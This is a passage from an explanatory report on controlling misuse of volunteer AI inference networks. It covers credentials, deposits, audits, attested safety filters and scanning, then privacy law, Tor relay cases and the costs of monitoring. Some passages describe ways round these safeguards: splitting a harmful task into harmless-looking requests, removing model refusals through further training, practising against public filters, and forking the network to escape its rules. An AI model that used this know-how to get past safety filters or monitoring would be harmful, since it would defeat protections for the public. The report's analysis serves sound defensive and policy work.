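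A coordinator like AI Horde's could run such a system. In a network without a coordinator, the nodes would need to share a list of spent tokens to stop a user from spending the same token at each node.

Anonymity also makes abusers harder to block. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that a service can refuse a bad request but can't cancel the sender's remaining blind-signature tokens. A newer scheme, Anonymous Credit Tokens, gives each user one credential with a hidden balance. After each request, the service returns a fresh credential with a lower balance. It can block a user without knowing who they are by not returning a credential. It can also deduct more for suspicious requests, so a user who sends several will use up their balance even though nobody can link the requests to each other.

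Suppose the balance starts at 100, and an ordinary request deducts 1 while a suspicious one deducts 20. Someone whose requests all look suspicious can make five. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, an honest user uses 1.19 per request on average and can make about 84 requests. But the seven harmless-looking pieces of a split task would use only 7.

Volunteer networks would have trouble adopting this scheme because the issuer and whoever checks the credentials must share a secret key. If every node had the key, any node's owner could issue credentials. Versions whose credentials anyone can check are possible but less efficient. The standards are also unsettled. In July 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, gave up on a related scheme. According to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous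 Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group could not develop an attractive version whose anonymity would withstand attacks by quantum computers.

### Deposits that a user can lose

*ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes requiring users to deposit money instead of passing an identity check. In one example, a user deposits $100 in digital currency and makes 500 anonymous requests. Each request includes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a deposit covers the cost without revealing whose deposit it is.

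Users who cheat on payment give away their own secret key. Each request uses a numbered ticket and must include the value

*y* = *k* + *ax*

where *k* is the user's secret key, *a* is a number calculated from the key and the ticket number, and *x* is a hash of the request. This equation describes a line, and one point on a line doesn't reveal *k*. Two points do. Suppose *k* is 7 and *a* is 3, and the user spends one ticket on two requests whose hashes are 2 and 5. The server receives the values 13 and 22. The slope is (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, so *k* is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7, and the server can claim the deposit.

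No formula of this kind can recognise a request for a weapon. For such cases, Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit, the policy stake, which the server can destroy if a prompt breaks the server's rules. The server can't keep the money, so it gains nothing from a false accusation. Destroyed stakes also appear on the public ledger, where others can count them. But the server still has to read and judge the prompt, and outsiders can't check its judgement unless someone publishes the text. The proposal also leaves open how the program would find the right deposit, since the ticket does not identify it.

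People who replied to the proposal doubted that users would stay anonymous. A former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the length and timing of answers could reveal which requests came from the same person. Another reply in *ZK API Usage Credits* noted that the deposit is public and that a currency exchange may know who made it. An investigator might therefore learn who bought access without learning what they asked.

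One commenter thought the main benefit was that a provider could not connect a user's questions about a local restaurant and about overthrowing the Iranian government. For the same reason, the provider could not connect the seven parts of a harmful task.

### Audits of the nodes' work

Other rules apply to node owners. In the Open Inference Market, Lin and Zhang want to deter owners from running a smaller model than the user paid for. After a node has delivered its answer and the receipt is on record, a newly published random number decides whether an auditor repeats the job. The network holds back each owner's pay for seven days, and an owner caught cheating loses all of it. Cheating doesn't pay if

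*p* × *d* × *E* ≥ *g*

where *p* is the chance of an audit, *d* the chance that an audit detects the cheating, *E* the pay on hold and *g* the gain from cheating on one job. A node that answers 2,000 requests a day has the pay for 14,000 on hold, so even rare audits are a deterrent. If audits detect 90% of cheating, about 0.32 audits per node per day are enough, including a twofold safety margin.

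At that rate, auditors check one job in roughly 6,300. The chance that they see any of a user's 20 requests is

1 − (1 − 1/6,300)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.3%

If each node answered 20,000 requests a day, auditors would check one in 63,000, and the chance would fall to 0.03%. The relative overhead of auditing falls as the network gets busier because audits cover a smaller share of its traffic. Auditors also can't focus on a suspicious user, because jobs are selected at random. Lin and Zhang chose random selection so that an operator could not single out particular nodes.

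Adding a check for harmful prompts would not deter users much. If each user had a policy stake of $100 and auditors recognised 90% of harmful requests, a harmful request would cost the user an average of $100 × 0.9 / 6,300, or 1.4 cents. Raising the average loss to $10 would require a stake of $70,000. The audits deter node owners because owners have a week's pay at risk, but a user may need the network only once.

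False accusations also limit what audits can do. Lin and Zhang calculate that if audits detect 90% of cheating, honest owners will lose more than 1% of their income when over 0.9% of checks lead to false accusations. Comparing two runs of the same calculation may be that reliable, but deciding whether a prompt is dangerous is much harder.

Comparing calculations takes some care because different graphics cards round numbers differently. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the node saves a fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's final hidden states once every 32 tokens. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full hidden states. An auditor then runs the prompt and answer through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the answer token by token, and compares the resulting values with the fingerprint.

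In tests on different graphics cards and software, honest runs had clear mismatches in at most 28 of the 128 values. When the researchers secretly added instructions to the prompt, at least 67 values did not match. With the limit set at 38 mismatches, the check made no errors, though the researchers chose that limit after studying results of this kind. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model partly on strangers' computers and used TOPLOC to check their work, with an option to check only a random sample.

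*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has other nodes check a node's answers, using about 1% of the computation needed for the original inference. A node can't tell whether it is answering a request or checking someone else's answer, so it can't be honest only when checking. The system relies on most of the checking nodes across the network being honest. Several of the researchers work for Gradient, the company behind Parallax.

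TOPLOC and VeriLLM test whether a node ran the right model on the right prompt, so a node that produces malware on request can still pass. The checks could still support a safety rule indirectly. If a network offered only models trained to refuse dangerous requests, or put a standard safety instruction before every prompt, they could expose node owners who swapped the model or dropped the instruction. But Ong and colleagues warn that small changes made through further training are much harder to detect, and people often remove refusals this way.

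Each audit also shows the prompt to at least one more person or machine. *NanoZK* (2026) avoids this with a cryptographic proof that the right model ran, which an auditor can check without seeing the prompt, though the node still reads the prompt. Such proofs have been very slow to produce for large models. According to Ong and colleagues, an earlier system called zkLLM would need about 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

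### Filters that prove they ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses attestation to prove that an AI agent's safety filter ran. The agent's developer loads an open-source filter and the agent into a trusted execution environment. The signed attestation covers the filter's code and a hash of the prompt and answer, so the user can confirm that this filter handled this exchange. Verification caught all 210 of the researchers' attempts to tamper with the filter, the attestation or the answer.

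The protected environment made responses and filtering 25% to 38% slower, and attestation took another tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 per hour, about 18 times as much as a basic unprotected one. Users have to trust the cloud company that runs the hardware and any outside services the protected program contacts. In this test, the program sent the text to another company's service to run the filter's model.

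The attestation doesn't show that the filter's result was correct. The test used Llama Guard 3, an open-weight safety classifier from Meta, which flagged 54% of the unsafe texts and 11% of the safe ones in a collection of toxic and harmless messages. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, these rates would produce 54 correct flags and about 110,000 false ones per million requests. A filter built for weapons or malware might do better. But the filter's code has to be public for people to check the attestation, and anyone can practise getting past a public filter on their own computer. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

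The system uses attestation to protect users from a developer who falsely claims to run a filter. In a volunteer network, the filter would protect other people from the user, so the user would have no reason to check the attestation. The coordinator or other nodes would have to check it and refuse to work with any machine that failed. Networks already built on trusted hardware, such as Cocoon, could add this rule most easily.

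Home graphics cards generally lack the protection that data-centre cards such as Nvidia's H100 offer. A volunteer with suitable hardware could instead run the filter on the computer's main processor, but it would be slow. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reports that running an 8-billion-parameter model this way was 100 times slower than on a graphics card and cost nearly 22 times as much. A much smaller classifier would be more practical.

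If the filter only blocks requests, nobody outside the protected environment has to learn anything. Sending an alert is harder to reconcile with privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes an arrangement in which only the business customer receives the full alert. This works when the customer is a company supervising its own staff or users, but in a volunteer network the customer may be the person the alert is about.

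In the OpenAI conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of private filters. Updates would be especially awkward for a volunteer network, because each new version of the filter has a new fingerprint that the other participants must agree to accept.

Users may also want to know what information about them an alert included. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) describes a system that lets information leave the protected environment only after recording its exact contents, recipient and purpose in a log the user can read. A second protected program keeps the log, and the program sending the information must wait for its confirmation. In a test with AI agents, this made tasks take 0.44% longer.

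With such a log, a user could check that a safety alert did not contain a whole conversation about their health. A criminal could also use it to find out about a report before police acted on it. The log doesn't prevent improper disclosures, but it makes them hard to hide. Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider will avoid misconduct that users could detect, because it wants to keep their trust, but an anonymous operator with no reputation to lose might not care about that trust.

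### Reports from the recipient

Encrypted messaging services also have to deal with abuse they can't read. In 2016 Facebook introduced message franking, which lets people report encrypted messages but prevents them from faking one. The sender's app adds a short code that is tied to the message but doesn't reveal it. Facebook stamps this code using a secret key and passes it on with the encrypted message. If the recipient reports the message, their app sends Facebook the text, the stamp and the key that opens the code. Facebook can then confirm who sent that exact message.

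The main argument for franking is that the service reads only what a recipient chooses to report. Its drawbacks are that senders can no longer deny what they wrote in private and that the method depends on careful cryptography. In 2018, Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues showed that Facebook's version let a sender deliver an abusive picture that the recipient could see but not report.

Franking depends on a recipient who objects to the message. On an AI network, usually only the person who asked for an answer receives it, and someone who requested malware won't report getting it. A node's owner could report a prompt, but only if the owner can read it. The victim of an AI-written phishing email has a reason to complain, but the sender pasted the text into an ordinary email, which doesn't carry the network's stamp. Franking could still help a user prove that a node had returned an illegal image they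 never asked for.

### Scanning on the user's device

The client could also check a prompt before encrypting it. Apple announced the best-known plan of this kind in August 2021. iPhones would have compared photos with hashes of known child sexual abuse material before uploading them to iCloud. Apple's reviewers could have viewed the matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches. Apple argued that it would learn nothing about anyone else's photos, and estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

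*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and colleagues, opposed such plans on the grounds that scanning gives others access to private data on a person's device, that governments could demand searches for other material, and that offenders could study the scanner to evade it. Other researchers produced unrelated pictures with matching hashes. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

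Hashes would miss most prompts, so an AI client would need a classifier, which makes far more mistakes. Users of open-source software could also delete the classifier. A network could require proof from trusted hardware in the user's device that the classifier had run. Akama and colleagues describe an earlier scheme, CACTI, that uses such hardware to enforce rate limits, and object that it excludes everyone whose device lacks the hardware.

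The table compares these rules. Its last column lists people or machines that would read the text because of the rule, in addition to any that already can.

| Rule | What it can prove | Whom one must trust | Who else reads the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous credentials | The user is within a limit | The issuer, to check identities; in STAR, also the hardware's maker | No one |
| Deposit with a policy stake | The user has paid | The server, to judge prompts fairly | The server, if it could not already |
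| Random audits | The node ran the agreed model | The auditor, and the operator who holds the pay | The auditor, for the chosen jobs |
| VeriLLM | The node ran the agreed model | Most of the checking nodes | The checking nodes |
| Attested filter | A particular filter ran | The hardware's maker or the cloud company | No one, if the filter runs inside and only blocks |
| Message franking | Who sent a reported message | The service that stamps messages | Whoever reviews the report |
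| On-device scanning | Nothing, unless trusted hardware runs the scanner | The client's developer and whoever decides what to look for | Whoever receives the alerts |

### When users can leave

These rules apply only to people who stay on the network. Others can start a fork without the rules, or run an open-weight model at home or on a rented server. Attestation can keep a modified node out of the official network, but members of a fork can accept one another's modified software.

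*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI at the point of use. Fifteen use technology already in commercial service, but they work only if the organisation running the model cooperates and the user has limited skills and resources. None was adequate against a state running the model itself. Further training can remove safeguards inside a model, although controls that a platform applies outside the model may survive. The ratings are based on evidence from four commercial companies, so they probably overstate how well the same measures could work in a volunteer network.

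A rule may still prevent some harm if leaving is inconvenient. If it blocks a share *r* of dangerous requests, and a share *m* of the people it blocks get equivalent help elsewhere, then

share of dangerous requests prevented = *r* × (1 − *m*)

A rule that blocks 90% of dangerous requests would prevent 18% of them from being met if 80% of the people it blocked found help elsewhere, and 63% if only 30% did. Nobody appears to have measured this share, *m*, for a volunteer network, so the argument over forks is largely a disagreement about its value.

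Many people would probably stay, because most users keep a program's default settings and a new fork has no volunteers to answer its requests. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware. One participant in the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal put the cost of running a leading model at around $50,000, and added that the models on their own high-end computer were far weaker. Renting a server is cheaper, but it usually leaves an account and payment record with a cloud company, so someone who switches from an anonymous volunteer network may become easier to identify, even if nobody reads their prompts.

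A protocol rule would deter casual misuse more than organised attacks, because the people who could do the most damage can most easily overcome these obstacles. A state agency or a profitable criminal group can afford the hardware and could have an AI model write the network's code, as the developer of SwarmLLM did with Claude. Many tasks don't need a network, because a small model on a home computer is enough.

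### Models that no participant holds in full

Leaving the network would be much harder if users could not obtain the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for strangers to train and run a model together without anyone ever holding all its weights. The researchers work for Pluralis Research, and their motive is commercial. If participants could copy the model, it would be hard to charge for its use and repay the people who trained it.

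As in Petals, each node holds a few layers. Someone could still collect the whole model piece by piece by rejoining under new names. To prevent this, neighbouring nodes keep changing their weights in ways that cancel out. Let *V* be the last matrix (a table of weights) on one node and *U* the first matrix on the next. The nodes choose a random matrix *T* that has an inverse, replace *V* with *VT* and *U* with *T*<sup>−1</sup>*U*, and then discard *T*. The model's answers stay the same because

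(*VT*)(*T*<sup>−1</sup>*U*) = *VU*

The same is true of single numbers. If *V* is 6 and *U* is 5, their product is 30. If *T* is 2, the nodes store 12 and 2.5 instead, and the product is still 30. But someone who copied the 6 before the change and the 2.5 after it gets 15, and mismatches like this across a whole model make its output nonsense.

In tests on models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 changes had almost no effect on the output as long as the nodes kept a high-precision copy of their weights. Making a change every 30 seconds added about 3% to the delay and 10% to the memory needed. Trying to repair a model made of mismatched pieces with further training took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train it from scratch. The researchers ran all these tests on single machines, not on a network of computers run by strangers.

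The protection also depends on how many nodes an attacker controls. Long and colleagues estimate the chance that an attacker collects a matching set of pieces within *N* changes as roughly

(*N* − 2) × (3*pR*)<sup>*S*</sup>

where *p* is the attacker's share of all nodes, *R* is the number of copies of the model that the network runs, and *S* is the number of pieces in each copy. Suppose a network of 1,000 nodes runs five copies in eight pieces each, and an attacker controls ten nodes. Then 3*pR* is 0.15, and the chance is about one in four million per change. With a change every 30 seconds, that adds up to about 27% over a year. If the attacker controlled five nodes, it would be only 0.1%. But a network that doubled its number of copies to serve more users would raise that figure back to 27%, unless it also had more nodes.

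If the protection held, a banned user could not copy the model and run it elsewhere, and a fork of the network would have to train its own model. The protection would not affect models people can already download, such as Llama and Qwen, so it would matter mainly for a future model that was clearly better than those.

It would also make some kinds of monitoring harder. Each change alters the hidden states that pass between nodes, so a probe trained on them would stop working until its owner adjusted it. Long and colleagues warn that nobody could inspect the complete weights or disable them, and that people could use such a network to host harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that participants with different interests jointly monitor the model and enforce rules for its use. The design only keeps the weights from being copied, so the participants would have to agree on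 those rules themselves.

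## What the law allows and what monitoring costs in privacy

Several of the rules above would have node owners, auditors or coordinators check strangers' prompts. Whether they may do so depends on laws written for phone companies, email services and large AI developers. No published court ruling or regulator's decision appears to have applied these laws to a volunteer inference node, so one can only infer from their wording how they apply.

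### Who may read a prompt in the United States

Federal wiretap law makes it a crime to capture other people's communications without court approval unless one of the parties has agreed beforehand. The penalty is up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*.

A party to a communication may record it, and a node that receives a prompt and answers it looks much like a party. A coordinator that only forwards the prompt has a weaker claim to being one, but it can ask users to consent in its terms of use. Some states, including California, require consent from every party.

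The U.S. Code (2023) also makes an exception for service providers, whose staff may intercept and use communications in the normal course of work if this is a necessary part of providing the service or protecting the provider's "rights or property". A filter that keeps abuse images off volunteers' hardware fits this description fairly well. An owner who browses strangers' prompts looking for suspicious people would find it harder to argue that the service required it. The same passage also forbids companies that provide voice services from listening in at random, except for quality checks.

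Another federal law, the Stored Communications Act, restricts what a service open to the public may voluntarily give the police. It makes exceptions for reports of child sexual abuse material and for emergencies in which someone could die or suffer serious injury. The Act covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services". Congress chose that phrase in 1986, when businesses sent their data out for processing, but it also describes an inference node fairly well.

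### A duty to report but not to search

*Reporting requirements of providers*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires a provider to report child sexual abuse material as soon as reasonably possible after gaining "actual knowledge" of it. Reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to police. The fine for a smaller provider's knowing and wilful failure to report is up to $600,000 the first time and up to $850,000 after that. But the law does not require providers to monitor their users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan".

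The reporting law defines a provider the same way the Stored Communications Act does. If that definition covers node owners, an owner who saw an illegal image would have to report it and preserve the contents of the report for a year. The law therefore gives cautious volunteers a reason not to look, because they would then have nothing to report. No comparable federal duty covers requests about malware, weapons or fraud.

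Congress also had a constitutional reason to leave out a duty to search. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not by private people, so a volunteer who finds a dangerous prompt doesn't need a warrant. But courts treat a private person as the government's agent if officials encouraged the search and the person did it to help them. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to drug tests that federal rules allowed but didn't require railways to carry out, because the government had strongly encouraged the tests.

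A law that made every node scan prompts could therefore turn volunteers into agents of the state, and defendants could ask courts to exclude the evidence from those scans. Police who gave volunteers a probe and asked them to run it would face a similar objection. AI Horde's filter is less open to this objection because the project built it to protect its own volunteers and servers.

Even after a lawful private search, the police may need a warrant to look further. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, but no Google employee had opened them. The Ninth Circuit held that an officer needed a warrant to open them. The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion about hash matches a year earlier. A classifier's flag on a prompt is much less certain than a hash match, so an officer who read the flagged text would learn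 more than the classifier had established, and doing so without a warrant would be harder to defend.

### European rules for intermediaries and personal data

The European Union's Digital Services Act prohibits governments from imposing on online intermediaries a general duty to monitor what they carry or to look for illegal activity. Authorities can still order a service to act on specific illegal content. A service doesn't lose its protection from liability by checking voluntarily and in good faith.

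The strongest protection covers services that only pass data on, without starting the transmission, choosing who receives it or changing the information. A PlanetServe user who forwards encrypted pieces of someone else's prompt appears to meet these conditions. A node that turns a prompt into an answer does not, because it produces new information. The owner of a middle node in Petals is harder to classify, because the node changes the numbers it receives but doesn't select the words of the answer.

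Volunteers might not qualify for this protection, because the Act covers services that people normally provide for payment. In *McFadden* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice extended an older version of the protection to a shop's free Wi-Fi because the Wi-Fi advertised the shop. A volunteer who lends a graphics card and gets nothing in return can't make that argument.

Data-protection law is a more immediate concern for a volunteer who reads prompts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts "purely personal or household" activity, but the Court of Justice interprets this exemption narrowly. In 2014 it refused the exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. The exemption probably wouldn't cover handling strangers' prompts for a public network either.

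Under the GDPR, an owner who runs the standard software on a coordinator's instructions is probably a processor, who needs a contract with the coordinator. An owner who decides to read prompts to look for criminals is using the data for their own purpose, and so becomes a controller. Controllers need a lawful reason to use the data, and must tell users how they use it, protect it and delete it when they no longer need it. Stricter rules protect information about health or political opinions, which people often type into AI models. Private parties may process data about criminal offences only where a law authorises them to, so a volunteer would have trouble justifying a private list of suspects. The same rule may affect AI Horde's log of flagged requests, because the association behind its coordinator is in Luxembourg.

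### Scanning private messages in late 2026

The EU's most heated argument about monitoring is over messages between people. A 2002 directive protects their confidentiality, but a temporary exception introduced in 2021 let companies scan them for child sexual abuse. That exception lapsed on 3 April 2026 because lawmakers could not agree to extend it. In July they adopted a new one, which anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1881, valid until 3 April 2028. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently scan under these rules.

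The exception covers services that let people communicate with each other. A prompt goes to a model, so the regulation probably neither permits nor forbids scanning on an inference network. It does show what safeguards EU lawmakers expect from anyone who scans private text. The European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) attaches these conditions, among others:

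- Companies must first assess the effect on privacy and consult the data-protection authority.
- Tools that scan text may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out what the message is about.
- A person must confirm a suspicion before the company reports newly found material or an adult's approach to a child.
- Companies must publish their error rates every year, tell users about the scanning and give them a way to complain.
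- They must delete data about a suspected case within 12 months.
- They may not scan end-to-end encrypted messages.

A probe that outputs only a score might satisfy the condition on text, but a person would still have to read whatever it flagged. In the worked example with 10,089 flags per million requests, reviewing each flag for two minutes would take 336 hours, and nearly all of the flagged conversations would be harmless. AI Horde has published no error rates, and one volunteer with a graphics card could hardly meet the other conditions.

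Lawmakers have been negotiating a permanent law since the European Commission proposed one in May 2022. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament wants to allow searches only of specific users and with a judge's permission, while the Commission and the member states' governments disagree. A leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November 2026 shows that at least nine countries want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming (an adult's attempt to win a child's trust for abuse).

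By late November, negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out of the law. A leak published on 1 December showed that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, had proposed dropping the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter reports that the German Bar Association warned this could allow companies to scan messages on people's devices before encrypting them. The next round of talks, supposedly the last, is due on 8 December. If it fails, the temporary rules continue until April 2028.

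### How the United Kingdom differs

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 goes further than current EU law by letting the regulator Ofcom order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. Before the Act passed, the government told Parliament that Ofcom would use this power only where technically feasible. Many cryptographers doubt that such scanning is feasible for encrypted messages.

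The Act is aimed at search engines and at services where users see one another's content. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that it covers AI chatbots with those features, such as ones that let users share what they generate or that search several websites. A network that only returns an answer to the person who asked may fall outside the Act. The Act could more easily cover AI Horde if its users can share images through it. Even if the Act covers a network, an order would need a recipient, such as AI Horde's coordinator, and Petals has no equivalent.

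### Whom the new AI laws bind

Recent AI laws mainly regulate the companies that develop models. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and reserves its main duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses a similar revenue threshold. Both laws require safety plans and reports of serious incidents, but neither requires anyone to monitor prompts on other people's computers.

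The EU AI Act places duties on providers, who put a model or an AI system on the market, and on deployers, who use a system under their own authority. It excludes personal, non-professional use from the definition of a deployer. A volunteer who serves strangers may not fit that exclusion, but the most demanding duties concern high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a node owner usually doesn't know what an answer is for. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than a volunteer can supply with a home graphics card.

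The company behind Llama or Qwen may have duties under these laws, but the prompts go instead to volunteers, who have almost no duties. The most practical target for a future law would be an operator such as BeeNet's, which runs a paid service and can read the jobs.

### What happened to volunteers who run Tor relays

For more than a decade, police have mistaken volunteers who run relays for the users whose traffic passes through them. The risk falls mainly on people who run exit relays, the last in the chain, because websites and victims record the exit's address.

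| Operator | What the police did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| William Weber, Austria | Searched his home in 2012 after someone sent abuse images through his exit relay | A court in Graz convicted him in 2014 of aiding their distribution and put him on probation |
| Two privacy campaigners in Seattle | Searched their home in 2016 over abuse material linked to their address | No arrests |
| Dmitry Bogatov, Russia | Arrested him in 2017 over online calls for unrest that came from his relay's address | Investigators dropped the case in 2018, after he had spent months in custody and under house arrest |
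| Artikel 5, an association in Germany | Searched a board member's home in 2024, the second search in its history | The association called a members' meeting about its future |

Weber's conviction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prosecution relied partly on chat messages in which he had recommended Tor for hosting such material. He said the messages were taken out of context. None of the four cases produced an acquittal, and the Seattle and Russian ones never reached trial. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, says in its legal guide for operators that it knows of nobody prosecuted in the United States just for running a relay, but it advises against running an exit at home. Newspapers report searches but not uneventful years, so these cases don't show the risk to any one of the thousands of operators.

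Most AI nodes would be less exposed to this kind of mistake, because a node normally contacts only the client or coordinator that receives its answer. People who run PlanetServe proxies or open Ollama servers are more like exit operators. A PlanetServe proxy gives its own address to the node that reads the prompt, and an open Ollama server may let a stranger's AI agent contact other services. A company that traced an attack to such a server would find the server's owner before it found the stranger.

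Running an image node carries a different risk from running a relay, because the node creates the picture on the volunteer's own hardware instead of passing on encrypted data. US law gives people a defence if they possessed fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroyed or reported them, but a volunteer could raise it only after the police had found something. A compulsory image scan therefore protects volunteers as well as the children in the pictures.

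Tor and AI Horde have opposite rules about monitoring. The Tor Project expects operators not to look at their users' traffic and removes relays caught spying on it, while AI Horde makes an image scan compulsory. Researchers have tested for spying on Tor by sending unique fake passwords through exit relays and checking whether anyone tried to use them. Tor's policy makes no exception for operators who mean well, because users can't distinguish them from thieves. Lawyers also advise operators against inspecting traffic, because doing so could break wiretap law. AI Horde's scan is compatible with part of Tor's policy, because nobody has to look through other people's requests.

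### Strangers who read and logs that remain

A user who sends a prompt to a volunteer already risks having the volunteer read it. Monitoring adds more readers, because someone has to check the flags. It also makes reading prompts a normal part of running a node, which gives dishonest owners an excuse. People ask AI models about symptoms, debts and divorces, and some of them are lawyers or are preparing to see one. The German Bar Association wants any scanning law to protect communication between lawyers and clients, but no classifier in the published tests is designed to recognise such communication.

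Storing prompts creates a longer-lasting privacy risk than letting a volunteer see them briefly, because stored records can leak. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chats in plain text. Courts can also compel a company to keep or hand over its records. In May 2025, a US judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, although the users had done nothing to attract suspicion. The order remained in force until September.

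Small volunteer projects may have little money for security or lawyers. A project can protect users from leaks and court orders by not keeping logs, but then it can't look for patterns across many requests, and investigators will have no logs to request. Keeping logs for a short time reduces the risk to users but also makes the logs less useful for monitoring and investigations.

### Innocent people under investigation

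In 2021, a classifier trained to recognise new abuse images flagged photos a San Francisco father had taken of his son's swollen genitals, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times the following year. A nurse had asked for the photos before a video consultation. Google closed the father's account and reported him, and police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and photos. The investigator found that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account, so he lost years of email and family pictures.

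Nobody knows how often this happens, but German figures give some idea of how many reports don't lead to a case. *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a release on the annual crime survey by Germany's federal police (BKA), states that the agency received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024. Of these, 106,353 (52%) concerned something criminal under German law. Heise online's *Sexual abuse* adds that the agency eventually passed about 16,000 cases to state authorities, roughly one for every 13 reports.

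The other 99,375 reports cover fewer than 99,375 innocent people, because one person can be the subject of many reports and US law covers some material that German law doesn't. Still, in nearly half of all reports, police employees had to look at content that was not criminal in Germany. These reports came mostly from large platforms, which can compare images with known files and employ reviewers. If a volunteer network reported text prompts based on a classifier, a far larger share of its reports would probably involve lawful content.

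### People who stop asking

Monitoring can also affect people who are never flagged. Researchers could measure this effect after Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "car bomb" and "al-Qaeda". Monthly views had been rising, but they fell by about 20% after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about NSA surveillance and then kept declining. Comparison groups of other articles showed no similar change. Reading encyclopedia articles about terrorism is legal, and students, voters and journalists have good reasons to do it.

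In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. They had people rate search terms by how embarrassing they were and how likely they were to cause trouble with the government. Searches fell most for terms that scored high on both, so the decline extended beyond terrorism to private matters unlikely to interest intelligence agencies.

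Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Sören Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, found that public interest in privacy faded quickly and use of privacy tools rose only slightly. The other two studies could not show why individual users changed their behaviour, and news about terrorism also affects what people look up. Both studies measured the reaction to a major government scandal. A notice that a volunteer project scans for abuse images might have no measurable effect.

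Still, the number of lawful questions lost could be large compared with the number of dangerous requests. Suppose 1% of a million requests are lawful questions on subjects that could look suspicious. If people stopped asking a fifth of them, the network would lose 2,000 lawful questions, while the classifier in the worked example would catch 90 dangerous requests. Some of the people deterred would run a small model at home instead and would lose only some quality in the answer. Those without suitable hardware would have to ask a company or not ask.

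### The case for monitoring

Children's rights are at stake as well as privacy. According to the EU regulation, sexual abuse seriously violates those rights, and victims suffer again each time somebody shares the images, sometimes for years. Reports from online services help police find children who are still being abused. When Europe's legal basis for scanning was about to lapse in March 2026, the head of Europol, the EU police agency, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, told the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" without a prompt agreement.

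The German figures also support this argument. Even if only one report in 13 becomes a case, that is about 16,000 cases in one year in Germany alone. Holger Münch, the president of Germany's federal police, said that police currently identify a suspect from 75% of leads.

Opponents reply that nobody has shown that mass scanning is proportionate. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer, a campaigner and former member of the European Parliament, quotes the European Commission's 2025 evaluation as finding that "available data are insufficient" to decide. He adds that the Commission could not connect the scanning to convictions. In *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, Breyer (2026) reports that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers urged the EU in an open letter to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The missing data weaken the case for making scanning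 permanent, but they don't prove that it fails, because police rarely record which tip led to a conviction, and scanning that helps rescue a child is valuable even without one.

Volunteers have their own interest in refusing some requests, since few would lend their hardware if they had to produce abuse images for strangers. Refusing a request is also much less intrusive than reporting it, since nobody has to learn who sent it. Users who dislike the rule can go elsewhere, which they couldn't do under a law that covers every messaging service. But a network that lets volunteers refuse some content has to decide what else they may refuse, and governments may ask it to extend the list, as critics warned they would with Apple's scanning plan.

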